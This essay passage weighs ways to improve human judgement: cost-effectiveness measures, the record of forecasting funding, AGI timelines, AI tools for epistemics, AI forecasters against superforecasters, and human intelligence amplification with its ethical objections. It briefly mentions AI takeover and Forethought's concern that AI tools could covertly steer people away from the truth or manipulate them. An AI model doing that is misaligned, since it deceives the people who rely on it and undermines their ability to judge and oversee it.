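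If the higher cost were 10,000 instead of 10, Lieder's measure would fall only to about 0.50, while the alternative would fall to 0.0002. The commenter argued that Lieder's measure therefore hides the risk of very high costs.

Lieder replied that the right measure depends on the decision. A donor with a fixed sum, whose money buys a proportional share of whatever the project achieves, should use E[B/C]. A funder who has promised to pay the whole cost should take the expected benefit and subtract what the same money would be expected to achieve elsewhere. The commenter's ratio suits a funder who pays for many such projects in full. For example, two projects costing 1 and 10 would together produce a benefit of 2 for a cost of 11, or 0.18 per unit of cost. The choice can matter in practice. Dividing Lieder's 8 million WELLBYs by $340,000 gives about 24 per dollar, compared with the reported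 35.

### Whether forecasting has paid off

In 2026 a forecaster argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. The forecaster, who had ranked first on the prediction market Manifold for about a year, estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on it, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, and millions on platforms such as Metaculus.

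For that much money, the critic expected results like those in other causes, where funding had freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages and the Against Malaria Foundation had saved about 200,000 lives. The critic knew of little evidence that forecasts had improved decisions about anything valuable in itself. Most of the money had gone to platforms and tools, including QURI's Squiggle. The critic argued that if forecasts were very useful, funders would mostly be paying teams to answer important questions. The critic thought funding continued because forecasting had become part of the movement's culture and was fun, which made it easy to mistake for useful work.

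FRI's chief executive, who acknowledged a conflict of interest, shared many of these concerns but thought the critic had underestimated FRI's impact. The chief executive said much of that impact was confidential, including advice to US national security officials and work that informed AI companies' safety policies. One public example was a tournament whose participants predicted that AI systems would soon master most existing benchmarks. This helped prompt Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, to request proposals for better benchmarks. The chief executive also pointed to citations in major policy reports and newspapers.

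These examples show that some people use forecasts, but they don't show how much good the forecasts did. Outsiders can't check confidential cases, although FRI said its funders had assessed them. Citations measure attention, and attention to a bad forecast can do harm. One commenter worried that FRI had made AI companies' policies worse, because expert forecasters in its tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI at only about 1%. FRI's chief executive conceded that forecasters had often underestimated AI progress. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also reports that AI models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most expert forecasters had predicted.

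The two sides also disagreed about what forecasting should compete with. FRI's chief executive compared its work with that of think tanks and research groups such as Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, because their benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. A grant that large shows the funder's confidence, but comparing the two organizations doesn't measure the benefits of either. Another commenter noted that most of FRI's case concerned AI, so its work should compete with AI safety projects. The chief executive broadly agreed.

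The founder of two forecasting companies gave a different explanation for the lack of results. The companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. According to the founder, clients who canceled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, especially when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up control. None canceled because the forecasts were inaccurate. The founder sells forecasting services, but if this account is right, paying for more accurate forecasts will achieve little until institutions are willing to use them. The founder wanted funders to study the rare organizations that use forecasts, and to test having leaders agree beforehand how a forecast will affect a decision.

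A researcher at the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested estimating the benefit of forecasts to an institution by multiplying its spending by the share that forecasts inform, and then by how much they improve that share. For example, if forecasts informed 1% of a $100 billion annual budget and made that part 2% more effective, they would be worth $20 million a year. If the improvement were only 0.02%, they would be worth $200,000. A critic distrusted calculations that multiply small percentages by large sums. The researcher replied that the share of a budget could be tracked directly but the improvement was harder to observe, and knew of no randomized trials that had measured it, though one was under way.

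By then Coefficient Giving had already decided to close its forecasting fund, as it said in a February 25, 2026 update to its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that support forecasting and sound reasoning. It had planned to award $8 million to $10 million through the request but now expected to support fewer projects. It lists the fund as inactive from March 30 and says that key forecasting grants continue through other funds, including the one for AI. Neither the update nor the listing gives a reason, so the closure doesn't show that forecasting failed.

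Sempere (2026) argued in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that prediction markets have struggled to connect with real decisions and that their operators may be tempted to turn them into casinos. Sempere disclosed that a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed. When QURI stopped new research, Gooen recalled that the FTX Future Fund and another fund had been interested in this kind of work, but that both had closed fairly quickly. Gooen added that most effective altruist funders now concentrate on other areas, such as AI safety and biological risks.

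### Comparing the results

LEEP and Lieder compared their results with different charities. LEEP calculated that giving cash to poor people through the charity GiveDirectly costs $746 per DALY-equivalent, which makes LEEP's own programs about 166 times as cost-effective. It cautioned that the comparison may not be fair, because researchers have studied GiveDirectly far more thoroughly. Lieder predicted that the behavioral project would be more than 100 times as cost-effective as the best global health charities. Comparing the two results requires a ratio between these benchmarks, as with QURI's tables of relative values.

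Suppose the best charities do ten times as much good per dollar as cash. Lieder's project would then be at least 1,000 times as good as cash and far more cost-effective than LEEP. But if a conversion error has made the project's total in WELLBYs 260 times too high, then by the same calculation it would be only about four times as good as cash and far less cost-effective than LEEP. We can't include forecasting in this comparison until someone estimates its benefits.

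Coefficient Giving's experience suggests that such estimates are harder to produce outside global health. In 2025 it closed a team that worked on how to prioritize among global catastrophic risks. The team's last leader explained that a separate research team works better in global health, where it can draw on new literatures and build quantitative models. The specialists who ran the catastrophic risk programs already knew more about their areas than the team did, and the team ended up mostly supporting their projects and trying to improve how they evaluated grants.

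## How the expected arrival of advanced AI changes the ranking

One of the first objections to Gooen's 2021 proposal was that too little time remained before AGI. Gooen agreed that work on wisdom and intelligence probably wouldn't be particularly useful if AGI were five years away. Gooen thought the work would matter much more if AGI were 30 to 100 years away, and that even a less than 30% chance of having at least 30 years was considerable.

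If an intervention would do B units of good when it matures in time, and the chance that it matures in time is p, its expected benefit is p × B. A slow intervention with a 30% chance therefore keeps 30% of its value. That is a modest loss in a field where a single suspected conversion error can change an estimate by a factor of 260.

### A fast tool and a slow child

Suppose a donor can fund either a software tool that will be ready in one year or a technology that makes a child more intelligent. The child will start doing research in about 20 years. Suppose also that AGI has the same chance, h, of arriving in each year, and that neither investment does any good unless it matures before AGI arrives. The chance that AGI hasn't arrived after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ, which gives the figures below. The last column shows how many times as much good as the tool the child's research would have to do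 for the two investments to have equal expected value.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait | Chance the tool is ready in time | Chance the child is ready in time | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 98% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 14 years | 95% | 36% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 7 years | 90% | 12% | 7.4 |
| 20% | 3 years | 80% | 1% | 69 |

The example makes optimistic assumptions about both options. Better AI may make the tool obsolete within months, and the child depends on a technology that isn't fully developed. If development took ten years, the child's chance in the 10% row would fall from 12% to 4%.

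People disagree about which row is right, partly because they mean different things by AGI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wants to raise human intelligence with genetic technology, uses the term for AI that could improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. In an *FAQ* about timing, Benson-Tilsen calls a 10% yearly chance of such AI an extremely aggressive estimate. A commenter on the FAQ thought the language models of 2031 would very likely be able to learn to build their own successors, and counted that as AGI, but expected the process to be slow, perhaps for many years.

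If AGI is the slow kind the commenter describes, it could arrive in 2031 and still leave human researchers with important work for years. The calculation should use the date after which a person's better judgement can no longer affect the outcome, which may be much later than the arrival of the first system that someone calls AGI.

### AI for epistemics

If advanced AI is expected soon, interventions that improve along with AI rank higher. One of these is AI for epistemics, which means using AI to help people and institutions form accurate beliefs and make better decisions. Gooen came to think it would probably be the main epistemic enhancement of the next 20 years or so. Training people in a complex subject such as Bayesian statistics is very expensive, whereas language models are improving quickly and a change to one popular model reaches all its users.

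Gooen (2025, *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*) argued that existing AI could already support software for high-level strategic analysis, but expected trust in it to grow slowly. Even if AI were going to transform the world in five years, such software might need three of those years to become capable enough and win institutions' trust. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a tool that takes three years has a 51% chance of being ready before AGI, compared with 80% for a tool that takes one year.

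Gooen also expected the benefits to be limited. Improving an organization's overall strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%, because organizations depend more on execution and advantages such as monopoly. Gooen added that bad major decisions often result from conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness, while someone who recommends the right course is ignored. In 2021, Gooen had said it was highly unusual for people to know what to do but be unwilling to do it. On the later view, better advice from people or AI would prevent fewer bad decisions.

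Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* in 2024. It proposes criteria for choosing projects. Finnveden looks for improvements that will last as models get better. AI researchers have repeatedly found that methods that exploit more computing power overtake those that build in human knowledge, so a hand-written forecasting procedure may soon be useless. Finnveden also avoids work that AI companies already have strong incentives to do, such as making AI agents more capable, and favors projects that show key actors, especially AI companies and governments, what these tools can do, because these actors' decisions will matter most when transformative AI arrives.

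A system that writes forecasting questions and later checks the answers meets these criteria, because more computing power lets it produce more training data. So do experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth when answers are hard to verify.

Finnveden made a rare attempt to quantify the value of better judgement, estimating that the probability of AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is a personal estimate and it assumes complete success, so a donor would still need to know how much a particular benchmark or tool would improve people's beliefs.

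Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes possible tools for five tasks: adding context to misleading posts, highlighting manipulative rhetoric, tracking public figures' reliability, testing AI systems for honesty and bias, and tracing claims to their evidence. Forethought roughly estimated that checking a tweet and writing a note would cost 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Highlighting rhetoric in an hour's reading could take 3 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and cost anywhere from $1 to hundreds of dollars. These are costs per use, and nobody knows how much each use would improve a reader's judgement. Forethought expected adoption and trust to be harder problems than the technology, partly because unreliable sources would have a reason to discredit any tool that rated them.

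AI may soon do much of the work of building tools that improve human reasoning. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) predicts that computing budgets, public trust and the difficulty of checking answers will then limit these tools more than model quality and programming effort will. If anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a tool in two years, the counterfactual value of funding it now is only two years of earlier use, unless the early version influences what comes later.

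Forethought thinks early AI tools could have lasting influence, because people tend to keep using what they already trust. This could also cause "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre or manipulative tool becomes popular first and better ones can't displace it. Forethought's other main worry is "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools steer people away from the truth and nobody can tell. That risk is small for short-range forecasts, which can soon be checked, but large for philosophy, where people can easily mistake a satisfying answer for a correct one. Forethought also worries that whoever has the best tools could use them to gain wealth and power, and that people who rely on AI could lose the habit of critical thinking. It recommends starting now on tasks that more AI labor may not speed up much, such as collecting human judgements about what wise decisions look like.

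### AI forecasters and the best humans

Forecasting is the easiest part of this work to test. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from data such as economic statistics. Its scores run from 0% to 100%, and an uninformed guess earns 50%, according to Epoch AI.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The results were more consistent with parity than with AI being more accurate. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November 2026, about four months later.

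Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that FRI was comparing the newest AI with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair. The people and the latest models answered different questions, so FRI has to adjust statistically for how difficult the questions were. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

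The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a more direct test in the summer of 2026, when it set ten professional forecasters against AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. The comparison doesn't depend on old human forecasts, so it answers much of Good Judgment's objection.

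The price of a good forecast has also fallen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that hiring a team of superforecasters could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. People choosing between policies need answers to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, but researchers know less about how well AI handles these.

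These results weaken the case for paying more people to make ordinary forecasts. They strengthen the case for research on conditional questions and on how to get institutions to act on the answers. One founder, explaining why clients gave up on forecasting, had already described getting institutions to act as the main obstacle.

### Human intelligence amplification

Benson-Tilsen, who posts online as TsviBT, spent about a decade on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Benson-Tilsen concluded that alignment is extremely difficult and that more money for it currently achieves almost nothing, and favors human intelligence amplification instead. This means substantially raising people's cognitive capacities, for example with genetic or neural technology.

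Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets a goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. It opens with a table comparing the methods, but Benson-Tilsen stresses that the table's numbers are made up. The overview's reasons for and against each method are more useful, and the table below summarizes some of them.

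| Method | Possible gain | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering (choosing or editing the genes a child inherits) | More than 50 IQ points | Preparing a cell so that it develops normally; the child can't consent and takes years to grow up |
| Editing genes in adult brains | 2 to 3 standard deviations at best | Delivering the edits; damage to DNA; brain development is already complete |
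| Linking areas of one brain with electrodes | Unclear | Probably needs over a million connections, while implants provide fewer than 10,000 and kill neurons |
| Transplanting neurons | Unclear | Risky surgery; new tissue may not connect usefully |
| Emulating a brain on a computer | Not limited by the size of a skull | Poorly understood neurons; distorted values; partial success could speed up AGI |

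The figure of 50 points is based on how well existing genetic scores predict IQ. They explain more than 12% of the variation, which implies a correlation of at least one third. Raising the score by 10 standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That is less than half of the seven standard deviations Benson-Tilsen wants, so ordinary parents would need better genetic scores or stronger selection to reach that target.

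It also assumes that the effects of many genes add up far beyond the range seen in living people. A critic commenting on the *FAQ* called this a grave error, arguing that the evidence covers only small, local effects and that side effects would take decades to measure. Benson-Tilsen accepts that pushing any trait too far brings health risks and expects the technology to level off for that reason.

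Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* dismisses much of Gooen's 2021 list, including drugs that improve thinking, as too weak. It calls removing lead a priority but notes that this wouldn't raise humanity's maximum intelligence, and it rejects language models with a one-word "no". Gooen and Benson-Tilsen therefore put AI tools at opposite ends of the ranking, largely because their goals differ. Gooen wants humanity as a whole to make better decisions, while Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people who can solve philosophical problems beyond anyone alive today.

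Recent progress in AI makes that "no" harder to defend. Benson-Tilsen has argued that current models mostly copy skills from human data and remain well behind people at producing new concepts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville explains that he had a similar doubt until models began solving important open problems in mathematics. Philosophical problems may still be harder for AI because no one can check a solution the way they can check a proof.

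### The reply to the timing objection

In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen (2026) urged effective altruists to fund reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. Readers replied that AGI might arrive before any such child grew up. Benson-Tilsen conceded that the children would then come too late, but thought nobody should be more than 80% confident of AGI within 15 years. A pause in AI development could also provide more time, and society would need some way to use it.

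The *FAQ* supports this with a calculation about speeding the technology up. Suppose more intelligent people would eventually make the world safe from AGI, and funding brings that date forward from 50 years away to 40. The funding then prevents disaster in every case where AGI would have arrived between those dates:

reduction in risk = (1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, the risk falls by about 5 percentage points. With a 10% chance, it falls by about 1 point, which is still a large benefit if the danger is human extinction. With a 20% chance, it falls by only about 0.01 points.

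The formula gives the benefit if success is certain. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the funding will both gain ten years and produce people who solve the problem, the expected benefit is a tenth as large. Benson-Tilsen doesn't estimate what gaining ten years would cost, so a donor can't compare the result with other uses of the money. Benson-Tilsen also calls some of the model's assumptions "rather questionable".

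Some people want to amplify adults instead, to avoid waiting for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this would be faster without a very large research effort. Each experiment on an adult brain might take months or years, whereas reprogenetics can use the genes and test scores of people already alive. Another reader suggested making AI safe first and then using it to develop human enhancement. That order would be better if alignment is feasible soon, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it isn't.

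In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, planned to award $2 million to $4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), by Benson-Tilsen, one of several people recommending grants, describes projects that might qualify, including reprogenetics, brain interfaces and research on ethics and regulation. Benson-Tilsen was open to AI tools in principle but would set a high burden of proof for them. The planned sum is small compared with the nearly $100 million that one critic says effective altruists spent on forecasting. This supports the claim that human enhancement is neglected, but it isn't evidence that the projects work.

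### Ethical objections to reprogenetics

Several objections would stand even if the technology worked in time. One commenter argued that discussing any form of eugenics drives away people from groups that have suffered oppression and genocide in its name, and undermines effective altruists' health work in poorer countries. Benson-Tilsen replied that reprogenetics can oppose eugenics, because parents would choose for their own children and no authority would decide which traits or people were good. But Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that a newcomer may not see the difference. A movement can lose members and trust over such a misunderstanding.

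Another commenter accepted that Benson-Tilsen wanted to avoid coercion and racism but pointed out that inventors don't control how societies use a technology. If one country adopted it and a neighbor banned it, people in the first might treat people in the second as inferior. Benson-Tilsen hadn't investigated this danger, but expected abilities to vary so much within both groups that no clear line would separate them. There is reason to doubt this reply, since people have often discriminated against groups whose abilities overlapped almost completely with their own.

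Inequality could also grow if only rich families could afford the technology. Benson-Tilsen wants it to be cheap, legal and widely available, and wants liberal democracies to develop it first. Stating these aims does not ensure they will be met, but donors could make their support depend on plans for achieving them. Benson-Tilsen also argues that the same methods could prevent millions of cases of disease. That is a substantial benefit, but parents could get most of it without selecting for intelligence.

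### What better forecasts of AGI would settle

If everyone learned that AGI was 50 years away, the objection that children grow up too slowly would lose most of its force. The objections about discrimination and consent would be as strong as before. The dispute over whether large genetic changes add up safely would also remain. That dispute is about effects, and only biological research can resolve it.

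If AGI were certain to arrive in five years, a child born now would be too young to help, but AI tools wouldn't automatically rank first. Institutions would still have to come to trust the tools within a few years, and people would have to find out whether that trust was justified.

Even if we knew when AGI would arrive, we still wouldn't know whether more intelligent people would make AI safer or build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen raised this question in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), expecting intelligence amplification to reduce the risk but inviting counterarguments. In the formula p × B, the date of AGI affects only p, so if B is negative, more time makes the intervention worse.
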